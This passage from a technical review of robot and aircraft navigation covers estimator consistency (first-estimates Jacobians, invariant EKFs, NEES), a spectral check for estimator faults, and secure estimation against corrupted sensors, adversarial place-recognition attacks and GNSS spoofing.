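whose determinant is 0.01. Because this is not zero, the matrix has an inverse, and the heading variance comes out at 200 times the measurement variance. With 1 cm of measurement noise, the heading sigma is 0.14 radians, or about 8°.

The landmark actually has only one distance. Using any single value for it in both rows would make the rows identical and the determinant zero, so the images would add no information about the heading.

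Two images constrain the heading only weakly, with a sigma of 8°, but a camera takes many. Suppose the heading sigma starts at 10° and the landmark's position is unknown. One image with each row reduces the heading sigma to 6.3°, ten with each row reduce it to 2.5°, and a hundred with each reduce it to 0.8°. The heading estimate hardly moves, because the predicted and measured offsets already agree apart from noise. After a hundred images with each row, a heading error of 10°, initially one sigma, is about twelve sigmas.

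Global position does not have this problem. A camera measures where a landmark is relative to the drone, so the coefficients for the two positions are equal and opposite whatever the current estimates are. Shifting both positions by the same amount therefore cancels out in every row. *FEJ-VIRO* (Jia, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding result for a drone-style estimator that also measures distances to radio beacons. The true system has four unobservable directions, but the standard linearisation leaves only the three for position.

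### Keeping the heading unmeasured

The simplest remedy, called first-estimates Jacobians, is to calculate the derivative at the first estimate and keep it. In the example, the filter would use $(1, -1.0)$ for every image, even after the distance estimate has changed to 1.1 m. The rows are then identical, and the heading sigma stays at 10°. The drawback is that the derivative is slightly wrong. If the landmark is 1.1 m away, a heading change of 0.1 radians shifts it by 11 cm relative to the camera's axis, but the fixed row gives 10 cm.

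Jia and colleagues tested first-estimates Jacobians in a system that combines a camera and an IMU with ultra-wideband radio, which measures the distance to three beacons. The beacons' positions are unknown, so the system has to estimate them too, and the whole arrangement can still rotate without changing any measurement. In simulation, the standard update made the three-sigma band for heading shrink rapidly as soon as the filter had located the beacons. With first-estimates Jacobians, the band did not shrink, and the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) was lower.

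Jia and colleagues also compared position errors on six recordings from VIRAL, a public dataset. The average error was 0.60 m with camera and IMU alone, 0.53 m with standard beacon updates, and 0.36 m with first-estimates Jacobians. In one recording, standard beacon updates increased the error from 0.65 m to 0.82 m, while first-estimates Jacobians reduced it to 0.48 m. False certainty about heading also makes the estimate less accurate, because it distorts the filter's weights. Position errors don't directly test consistency, which they checked only in simulation.

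Another remedy, the observability-constrained EKF, chooses its linearisation points so that the correct number of directions stays unobservable. According to Barrau and Bonnabel, it also keeps the expected errors at those points as small as possible. Their alternative, the invariant EKF, can use the latest and best estimate for every derivative because it redefines the error instead of restricting the linearisation points.

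In the drone example, a standard filter describes its uncertainty by the error in $p$ and the error in $\theta$. An invariant filter replaces the error in $p$ with

$$e = \delta p - d\,\delta\theta,$$

where $\delta p$ and $\delta\theta$ are the original errors. This is the landmark's position error after allowing for the rotation that the heading error causes. The measurement depends on $e$ alone, so its row in the new variables is $(1, 0)$ at a distance of 1.0 m and also at 1.1 m. The heading column is zero in every image, and no change of estimate can make the filter gain information about it. The distance comes back in only when the software converts $e$ into a position on the map.

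*Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (Brossard, Barrau and Bonnabel, 2019) extends the idea to any system whose measurements stay the same under a known transformation. Their example is a point that rotates about the origin. In Cartesian coordinates, a small rotation moves the point at right angles to its position vector, so the direction of movement depends on where the point is. In polar coordinates, the same rotation changes only the angle, wherever the point is. They prove that the filter's information about the unobservable directions can never increase if the error is chosen so that those directions don't depend on the state.

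They also ran 1,000 simulations of a wheeled robot that drove seven circular loops past 20 landmarks. The standard EKF was inconsistent. The invariant filter and iSAM, an optimisation program that finds the most likely path given all past measurements, did best on the NEES. The observability-constrained filter became slightly less consistent after the first loop. The invariant filter took about as long to run as a standard one.

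### A good repair in simulation and a small one in flight

Many newer systems use a sliding-window filter, which solves for the last few poses together and then drops the oldest. The rows that involve the dropped pose keep their old derivatives while the estimates of the remaining poses continue to change. This causes the same mismatch as with the hovering drone.

Lisus and colleagues set two requirements for such a filter. Let $N$ hold the directions that the sensors cannot measure. First, the linearised problem must satisfy $H N = 0$ when $H$ and $N$ come from the same estimate, so that the linearisation respects the limits of the sensors. Second, $H N = 0$ must still hold when $H$ and $N$ come from different estimates, so that the linearisation continues to respect those limits after the estimates change.

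They simulated a robot with an IMU and a stereo camera for 250 seconds, and repeated the run 100 times with different noise:

| Version of the filter | Heading error | Heading NEES (expected 1) | Position NEES (expected 3) | NEES of the full state (expected 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error definition | 5.4° | 4.95 | 3.45 | 22.1 |
| Invariant error definition | 4.1° | 1.17 | 3.21 | 15.5 |
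| Invariant, without a simplification in the IMU derivative | 60.1° | 1,089 | 120 | 1,728 |

The full state includes velocity and the IMU's biases as well as the pose. A heading NEES of 4.95 means the standard filter's standard deviation for heading was too small by a factor of about 2.2. The invariant version nearly removed this overconfidence, and position was close to consistent in both versions, as the theory predicts.

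The filter in the last row uses a derivative that looks more exact but violates the first requirement, and it performed far worse than the standard filter. The problem disappeared when the researchers used preintegration, which combines all the IMU readings between two images into a single measurement of relative motion. The heading NEES was then 1.18, even without the simplification.

On real data the benefit was much smaller. Lisus and colleagues tested both error definitions on five machine-hall flights from EuRoC, a public drone dataset. The full-state NEES was between 548 and 1,084, compared with an expected value of 15. The invariant version had the lower value in every flight, but by less than 2 per cent. The position NEES improved more, ranging from 131 to 210 with the invariant version and from 184 to 363 with the standard one. For heading, the standard version was slightly better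 in three of the five flights.

Lisus and colleagues had not expected any version to be consistent on real flights, citing imperfect camera calibration and feature matching, which they left out of the study. They also argue that the estimates are reliable despite their inconsistency because position errors were only 11 to 20 cm. That is reasonable for a person who reads only the position, but even in the invariant version the position sigma was too small by a factor of about seven or eight. That is enough for another filter to give these poses too much weight or to reject correct fixes that disagree with them.

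### Sensor biases that absorb a conflict

An accelerometer reports a small acceleration even at rest, and this bias changes slowly with time and temperature. The estimator cannot measure the bias directly, so it estimates it along with the pose. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026), in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, call the biases a "dumping ground" for uncertainty, because the estimator can change them to account for almost any disagreement between the sensors.

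Suppose a drone is hovering and blurred images make it appear to accelerate sideways at 0.05 m/s². The accelerometer correctly reads zero. An accelerometer bias of −0.05 m/s² would reconcile the two, so the estimator adopts it and the residuals become small. If the drone then turns towards a blank wall, the camera supplies no features and the estimator has to rely on the accelerometer. It subtracts the false bias from every reading, which alone puts the position estimate 2.5 m off after ten seconds. If the reported sigma of the bias is 0.005 m/s², that uncertainty contributes only 25 cm to the position sigma.

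This error also leaves no residual. Every extra unknown adds a column to $H$, so the solver can exactly fit another pattern of measurement errors.

Lanegger and colleagues deliberately caused such a failure in RoVIO, a widely known visual-inertial estimator. They flew a drone fast enough to blur the images and steered it towards featureless surfaces, while another system recorded its true position. The error mostly stayed within RoVIO's three-sigma bounds along one horizontal axis, but it left the bounds along the other two axes at about 60 seconds and again at about 120 seconds, as the estimate first drifted and then diverged.

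They had planned the same test for DLIO, which combines an IMU with a lidar, but DLIO does not output a covariance. They take this as a sign that practitioners do not rely on covariances in general. Engineers also tend to tune the measurement covariances until the robot performs well in its usual surroundings, so the covariances become weights and no longer describe how large the sensor errors are.

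### Correcting the covariance with data

The simplest correction is to multiply every sigma by a constant learned from flights whose true path is known. On the five EuRoC flights, the invariant filter's position sigma was too small by a factor of 6.6 to 8.4, so multiplying it by about 7.5 would have worked fairly well for all of them. Its heading sigma was too small by a factor of 2.1 to 8.3, which is too wide a range for one constant. All five flights were in a machine hall, so even the position factor may be wrong elsewhere.

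A neural network can predict a different covariance for each image, much as the runway-corner network does for each corner. This works best if the predicted covariance is applied to the image measurements before the filter uses them. The filter then gives a blurred image less weight, so it changes its bias estimates less to reconcile that image with the inertial data. Widening the pose covariance afterwards still warns other software that the pose is uncertain, but doesn't correct the pose.

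Training does not always require the true path. Lanegger and colleagues cite *Statistical Uncertainty Learning for Robust Visual-Inertial State Estimation* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) as a method that checks whether features are consistent across several views and gives less weight to unreliable ones. This check would probably miss errors that many features share. For example, if a camera in a stationary train films a neighbouring train pulling out, the features on the moving train are consistent across views, and they all imply that the camera is moving.

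Wider measurement sigmas do not remove the false heading information either. In the hovering example, doubling the measurement sigma only makes the filter take four times as many images to reach the same false certainty of 0.8°. Lanegger and colleagues object more broadly that learned methods are typically tied to their training data, as the runway detector was in the fog at Charlotte.

### Looking for jumps in the velocity

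Lanegger and colleagues instead ignore the covariance and examine how smoothly the estimated velocity changes. They reason that when the IMU and the other sensor conflict, they repeatedly pull the velocity estimate in different directions, which makes it jumpy. A drone's real motion is mostly slow, with its power concentrated below 3 Hz, so rapid fluctuations suggest such a conflict.

The software takes the last second of velocity estimates, measured along the drone's own axes, and splits them into frequencies with a Fourier transform. It then adds up the power above a cut-off frequency, which gives the mean square of the fast part of the signal, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. For DLIO, the best threshold was 0.000225 m²/s² above 25 Hz, which a steady vibration of about 2 cm/s in the estimated velocity would reach. RoVIO's threshold corresponds to a vibration of about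 3 mm/s, and the researchers warn that such a low threshold could cause false alarms on faster flights.

The check needs no model of the fault and no access to the estimator's internals. The researchers tried it on 23 minutes of outdoor flight with three estimators: RoVIO, DLIO and RIO, an in-house program that combines an IMU with radar. They labelled about 1.5 minutes as faulty and 17 minutes as healthy.

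| Estimator | Cut-off | Faulty data detected | Share of alarms that were correct | Detected, tuned on healthy data only | Correct alarms, tuned on healthy data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLIO (lidar) | 25 Hz | 58% | 84% | 57% | 86% |
| RoVIO (camera) | 10 Hz | 60% | 71% | 45% | 84% |
| RIO (radar) | 25 Hz | 51% | 61% | 53% | 58% |

According to the paper's abstract, the check detected 51 to 58 per cent of failures with a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 60 to 84 per cent. However, the paper reports a detection rate of 60 per cent for RoVIO. With a single cut-off of 4 Hz for all three estimators, the check found half the faulty data at 78 per cent precision.

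The last two columns are useful in practice because their settings come from recordings of healthy flights, which are easy to collect. The researchers set the threshold so that 1.5 per cent of the healthy data exceeded it, and chose the cut-off from the same data. The other columns use the settings that scored best on the labelled flights, so their results are probably somewhat optimistic.

Precision also depends on how common failures are. At the 4 Hz setting, the false alarms add up to about 12 seconds of the 17 healthy minutes. If failures were ten times rarer and nothing else changed, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. A drone that lands at every alarm would then interrupt many good flights.

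The detection rates count tenth-of-a-second pieces of data, not whole failures. A rate of 58 per cent could mean that the check found nearly every failure after a delay, or missed some completely. The paper does not separate these cases or report how long the alarms took, which matters for a drone close to a bridge.

### What agreement between estimators can label

The researchers had no reference system for the outdoor flights, so they compared the three estimators' velocities in pairs for each tenth of a second. They labelled two estimators healthy if their velocities agreed to within 0.2 m/s, and labelled the third faulty if it differed from both by more than that. When several estimators had clearly drifted, a person assigned the labels.

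This works if at least two estimators are right. If two are wrong in the same way, the rule labels them healthy and the correct one faulty. Using different sensors makes this less likely, but all three estimators also use inertial measurements, so an error in those measurements could make all three wrong in the same way.

The 0.2 m/s limit is also coarse for these flights, where the average speed in the healthy data was only 0.14 m/s. At that speed, an estimator that reported no movement would pass as healthy. An estimator with a steady velocity error of 0.1 m/s would also pass, though its position would be 6 m off after a minute. The spectral check is worst at finding this kind of slow drift, because the drift adds no rapid fluctuations. The labels therefore leave out many of the failures that the check would miss, and the true detection rate may be lower than the one in the table.

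The deliberately difficult RoVIO flight is a better reference because the true path was known. The check spiked both times the error left the three-sigma bounds, when the estimate drifted at 60 seconds and when it diverged at 120 seconds. It also raised alarms during the first 20 seconds, before and around take-off, when the pose error was low. Lanegger and colleagues suggest that these early alarms occurred because the bias estimates had not yet settled.

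Overall, the check classified 85 per cent of that flight correctly. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the share of faulty data. On the 23-minute dataset, a program that never raised an alarm would be correct about 92 per cent of the time.

### Repair the covariance or judge from outside

Sansoni and Tosetti want every SLAM system to output a pose with a covariance whose consistency others can verify, and they want researchers to treat that consistency as a main measure of success. Current standard measures compare the estimated path with the true one and do not test the covariance. Sansoni and Tosetti trace this practice to two benchmarks released in 2012, TUM RGB-D for indoor robots and KITTI for cars, and to the earlier move from filters to optimisation. Lu and Milios, who pioneered that move, had conceded that the assumptions behind their covariances were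 "probably difficult to justify".

They also argue that a robot needs its covariance to act well. A robot that plans its path to reduce its uncertainty, for instance by returning to a familiar landmark, has no reason to do so if its heading sigma has already shrunk by mistake. They also reject the idea that consistency has to take too much computing time, since iSAM could already recover exact covariances while the robot was moving.

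The EuRoC results support their complaint about benchmarks. Position errors of 11 to 20 cm would look respectable in a ranking by accuracy, which would not show that the position NEES was more than 40 times its expected value. Such datasets already include the true paths needed to compute the NEES, so reporting it would take little extra work. A ranking that used NEES would also have to reward sharpness, or developers could score well by making every covariance very wide.

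Lanegger and colleagues are more pessimistic about the covariance itself. They think it depends on sensor models that are rarely accurate or Gaussian, and that tuning in advance cannot account for unforeseen disturbances. The five flights give their view some support too, because a filter with the theoretically correct treatment of heading was still far from consistent.

The two proposals suit different failures. Testing the covariance against true paths can reveal false heading information, understated sensor noise, and any other error that recurs from flight to flight, so developers can fix these errors before the system enters service. The spectral check would probably miss false heading information because it doesn't make the estimate less smooth. It might also miss a false loop closure, which changes the estimated position but doesn't necessarily affect the velocity.

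The spectral check is better suited to detecting a sudden conflict in flight, such as when blurred images made RoVIO's estimate wrong. A consistency score from earlier tests cannot reveal such a conflict as it happens, and the covariance RoVIO reported did not reveal this one. But the check's alarm does not give the size of the error, so a Kalman filter cannot use it as a weight and a designer cannot compare it with an alert limit. Lanegger and colleagues propose using the alarm to reset the estimator, switch to another one, or turn off a sensor.

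Slow drift under conditions absent from the tests can escape both. RoVIO tended to fail gradually like this, which the researchers say is probably why the check, when tuned on healthy flights, found only 45 per cent of RoVIO's faulty data. Detecting such drift requires a measurement that does not share the error, such as an independent position fix.

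## When the error is chosen by an attacker

The protection level for runway corners assumes that each corner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. No such figure exists for an attacker, who decides when to falsify a measurement and by how much. An attacker may leave 10,000 approaches alone and then interfere with one because the weather is bad or a particular aircraft is landing.

A designer could assume that one corner is certain to be false. In the example with four corners at 1 km, the test was allowed to miss one fault in 80 because faults were rare. If a fault is certain, the test may miss only about 5 in a million, and the along-track bound rises from 442 m to about 575 m. That increase is modest given that the assumed probability of a fault rises 2,500-fold. The number of false corners is a bigger problem. Two or more chance errors in one image were rare enough that their probability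 could be subtracted from the risk budget, but an attacker who can falsify one corner may well be able to falsify two, and then no finite bound exists.

The bound also assumes that a fault points in the direction that moves the pose furthest for the least residual. This is cautious for accidental errors because, when orientation is unknown, a random error spread over all eight corner coordinates leaves on average a quarter of its squared length in the residual. An attacker who knows the geometry can choose a much more effective error than a random one, so the designer has to expect the worst direction. *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (Kim, Narendran and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations and on real drones that false sensor data can lead a drone off its route without triggering a residual alarm.

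Conformal prediction loses its guarantee too, because an attacker is free to create images unlike those in the calibration set.

### Counting corrupted sensors

Research on secure estimation assigns no probabilities to the errors and limits only how many sensors an attacker can corrupt. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) allows each false reading to take any value, because an attacker need not follow a noise model or keep the error small.

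The measurements are

$$z = \Phi x + e,$$

where $x$ is the unknown state, such as the pose, and $\Phi$ plays the part of the Jacobian $H$. The corruption $e$ is zero for every honest sensor and nonzero for at most $q$ others. For measurements without noise, Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, proved that corruption of any $q$ sensors is detectable exactly when the rest still determine the state after removing any $q$. It is correctable, meaning that the estimator can recover the true state, exactly when the rest still determine the state after removing any $2q$. Fawzi and colleagues had proved a version of the correction result in 2012 and pointed out that error-correcting codes have to meet the same condition.

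Corrupted sensor readings go undetected only if all the readings, corrupted and uncorrupted, fit some false state. The uncorrupted sensors must then give the same readings for the false state as for the true one, which is impossible if their readings together are enough to determine the state.

Correction is harder because the estimator also has to choose between explanations, which may attribute the error to different sets of $q$ sensors. Two such explanations both treat the sensors outside these sets as honest, so if those sensors determine the state, the explanations must give the same state.

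### How many false corners a landing system can tolerate

Each of the four runway corners counts as one sensor that supplies two numbers. A full pose has six unknowns. Removing one corner leaves six numbers, so the system can in general detect one corrupted corner. Removing two leaves only four, so the system cannot correct the corrupted one. If a trustworthy sensor supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain. Any two corners then determine the position, so the system can correct one false corner.

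The table extends the count to 20 keypoints, ten along each runway edge:

| Keypoints | Orientation | Corrupted keypoints detectable | Corrupted keypoints correctable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 corners | Unknown | 1 | 0 |
| 4 corners | Supplied | 2 | 1 |
| 20 along the edges | Unknown | 9 | 4 |
| 20 along the edges | Supplied | 18 | 9 |

When the orientation is unknown, a system with 20 keypoints is guaranteed to detect at most nine false ones and correct at most four. If an attacker corrupts all ten on one edge, the remaining ten lie on a single line. Rotating the aircraft about that line doesn't change where they appear in the image, so they can't determine the pose. Counting only measurements and unknowns would suggest that the system can correct eight.

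The same geometry limits how much more images can help. Fawzi and colleagues found that almost all linear systems can eventually correct for corrupted sensors if fewer than half are corrupted, which for four corners would mean one. *Secure Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles against Adversarial Cyber Attacks* (2016) gives the same limit when the attacker switches between sensors over time. Four corners are an exception when the aircraft's orientation is unknown. If only two corners are uncorrupted, rotating the aircraft's whole path about the line between them leaves both in the same place in every image. An accelerometer's measurement of gravity would resolve this ambiguity, provided the attacker cannot falsify it.

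An attack that is detectable in general can still be missed in particular cases. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the conditions for detection to nonlinear systems, where the remaining measurements must also never be identical for two different states. Three points can fit up to four poses, so a false fourth corner might agree with one of the wrong poses. A rough position from another source would usually rule that pose out.

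With noise, the guarantee covers only large errors. Lee and colleagues assume that the noise at each sensor stays below a limit $v_{\max}$. If their residual test raises no alarm for $p$ sensors, of which at most $q$ are corrupt, the error in the state is at most

$$\frac{(\sqrt{p}+1)\sqrt{p-q}}{\rho}\, v_{\max}.$$

With four corners, one of them false, the numerator is about 5.2. $\rho$ measures how strongly the remaining corners respond to the change of state that affects them least, after removing the corner whose loss weakens this response most. In a nearly head-on view, $\rho$ is small and the permitted error is large, as it was for the four-corner protection level.

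Correction can also require a lot of computation. To correct four false keypoints out of 20, the method of Lee and colleagues fits the state to each of the 4,845 possible sets of 16 keypoints and keeps the solution that the fewest keypoints contradict. The method resembles RANSAC, but it tries every set and gives the right answer whenever the correction condition holds and there is no noise.

These counts assume that the attacker has to corrupt keypoints one by one. But all the keypoints come from one camera and one network, so an attacker who controls the image can change all four corners together. That exceeds every four-corner limit in the table.

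### Attack detectors for place recognition

In visual place recognition, a robot compares its whole current image with stored reference images and takes the position of the best match as its own. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attack detector would help such a robot.

One experiment used two recorded routes, one through an office and one across a campus, each divided into zones. In each zone, the chance of an attack on each image was 10 per cent at one driving speed and 70 per cent at the other, and the robot was not told which speed was safer. Speed stands in for any choice that affects a vehicle's exposure to attack, such as its route or which sensor it uses.

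The detectors were also simulated, each raising alarms at random with one fixed probability for attacked images and another for clean ones. The robot could reject position estimates that triggered an alarm. After ten alarms, it tried each speed for ten images and continued at the one with fewer alarms.

The table shows the position error along the route for three recognition methods, averaged over 100 random arrangements of the zones. "75/25" means the detector catches 75 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 25 per cent of clean images.

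| Route and method | Mean error, no detector | Mean, 50/50 | Mean, 75/25 | Mean, 95/5 | Largest error, no detector | Largest, 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, AP-GeM | 0.83 m | 0.84 m | 0.42 m | 0.30 m | 34.7 m | 34.7 m |
| Office, NetVLAD | 1.35 m | 1.40 m | 0.69 m | 0.49 m | 35.5 m | 34.2 m |
| Office, SALAD | 0.60 m | 0.57 m | 0.25 m | 0.16 m | 35.3 m | 32.5 m |
| Campus, AP-GeM | 1.03 m | 1.01 m | 0.49 m | 0.35 m | 81.7 m | 81.7 m |
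| Campus, NetVLAD | 1.44 m | 1.41 m | 0.57 m | 0.35 m | 81.6 m | 81.6 m |
| Campus, SALAD | 0.65 m | 0.67 m | 0.38 m | 0.29 m | 80.8 m | 78.6 m |

The 75/25 detector roughly halved the mean error. While the robot tries the two speeds, this detector raises on average six alarms per ten images at the unsafe speed and three at the safe one, so the robot usually picks the safe speed. The 50/50 detector averages five at either speed, so its alarms don't help the robot choose.

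The median error was between 0.09 and 0.20 m in every case, and the largest error hardly changed. The detector therefore made large errors less frequent but did not reduce their size. For integrity, a rare 80 m error that passes as valid matters more than the mean error. False alarms are also a problem, because a robot that rejected every flagged estimate would lose a quarter of its good ones.

Malone and colleagues applied all these attacks digitally, to the numerical description that a network had already computed from each image. They didn't alter a real scene or interfere with a camera, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause such errors in the street. They also measured the place-recognition output directly, whereas a false measurement does harm only if it survives sensor fusion and the later stages of control, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in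 *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors. A filter with a good position estimate might well reject a sudden jump of 35 m.

The simulated attacker was also less capable than a real one might be. The attacks did not adapt to the detector, which was equally likely to catch harmful and harmless attacks. A real detector that misses a manipulation in one image will probably miss it in the next, so ten attacked images in a row would probably escape detection more often than the one time in a million expected if each image had an independent 75 per cent chance of being caught. An attacker who can test against a copy of the detector can also look for manipulations that it misses, so a detection rate measured on known attacks may not hold for new ones.

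### Counterfeit satellite signals

Aircraft already encounter deliberate errors in satellite navigation. ICAO (2026) distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Jamming stops a receiver from using satellite signals, so it can no longer compute a position from them. In spoofing, a transmitter broadcasts imitation signals that lead the receiver to compute a false position, which can be hazardously misleading.

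According to an FAA presentation, the receiver in a spoofed aircraft treats the signal as legitimate. A report on spoofing hosted by ICAO has a chapter on the concern that a corrupted receiver may appear normal. The mathematics of RAIM would predict this. Garmin's avionics manual page *Suspected Spoofing* explains that complete spoofing affects every signal the receiver uses. If the false ranges are consistent with one another, they leave no residual, just as the corners of the wrong parallel runway leave none, and the receiver can report a small uncertainty around a false position.

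EASA describes jamming and spoofing as increasingly severe and sophisticated. On 3 July it issued the fourth revision of its safety bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026).

The FAA presentation describes aircraft in which some systems remain wrong and begin to produce alerts even after the aircraft has left the affected area and is receiving correct signals again. Spoofing can also cause repeated false terrain warnings that the crew cannot silence. The presentation lists desensitisation among the consequences, which is dangerous because a later warning may be real.

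### What the attacker must not control

A motion check compares changes in the reported position with how the vehicle should be moving. Garmin's manual suggests suspecting spoofing if the ground track or speed doesn't fit the aircraft's heading, its airspeed and the expected wind. The check assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the heading and airspeed. It limits how fast the false position can move away from the true one, but not how far it can get.

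Map checks, such as testing whether four corners fit the known shape of a runway, work only if nobody has changed the map. If every surveyed coordinate were 50 m too far east, the computed position would be too, and the fit would still be perfect. Malone and colleagues expect designers to store reference images as read-only data. Their tests suggest that the images should also stay secret, because data copied from them misled place recognition more than random changes did.

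Running several different networks gives partial protection. In a separate test on street images, Malone and colleagues digitally altered the images to mislead one network, using the true locations to maximize the effect. That network's share of matches within 3 m of the true location fell from 86 to 25 per cent. For three networks that the alterations did not target, the share fell from 71 to 60, from 68 to 46 and from 85 to 68 per cent. A second network may expose some manipulated images, but a designer cannot estimate how often both will fail by multiplying their failure rates, because the failures are not independent.

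Sensors that work on different physical principles offer better protection if the attacker cannot reach them all. Suppose an aircraft has satellite, camera and inertial positions. By the secure-estimation condition, three independent positions are enough to correct one false one. But many inertial systems use satellite positions to correct their drift. Sansoni and Tosetti describe how spoofing can make an aircraft's inertial position wrong through these corrections. The satellite and inertial positions then match at the false location, and a majority vote rejects the camera position, which is the only correct one.

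Such dependence can be hard to find. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026), a safety bulletin for airline pilots, warns that interference affects some systems not previously recognised as dependent on satellite navigation. Designers therefore have to find out where each sensor gets its corrections, time and map, as well as how often it fails.

A safety measure can create this kind of dependence in a camera landing system. For example, the software may use an external position to limit where it looks for the runway. If that position comes from a spoofed satellite receiver, the software can end up searching at the wrong runway, and the camera then appears to confirm the false position.
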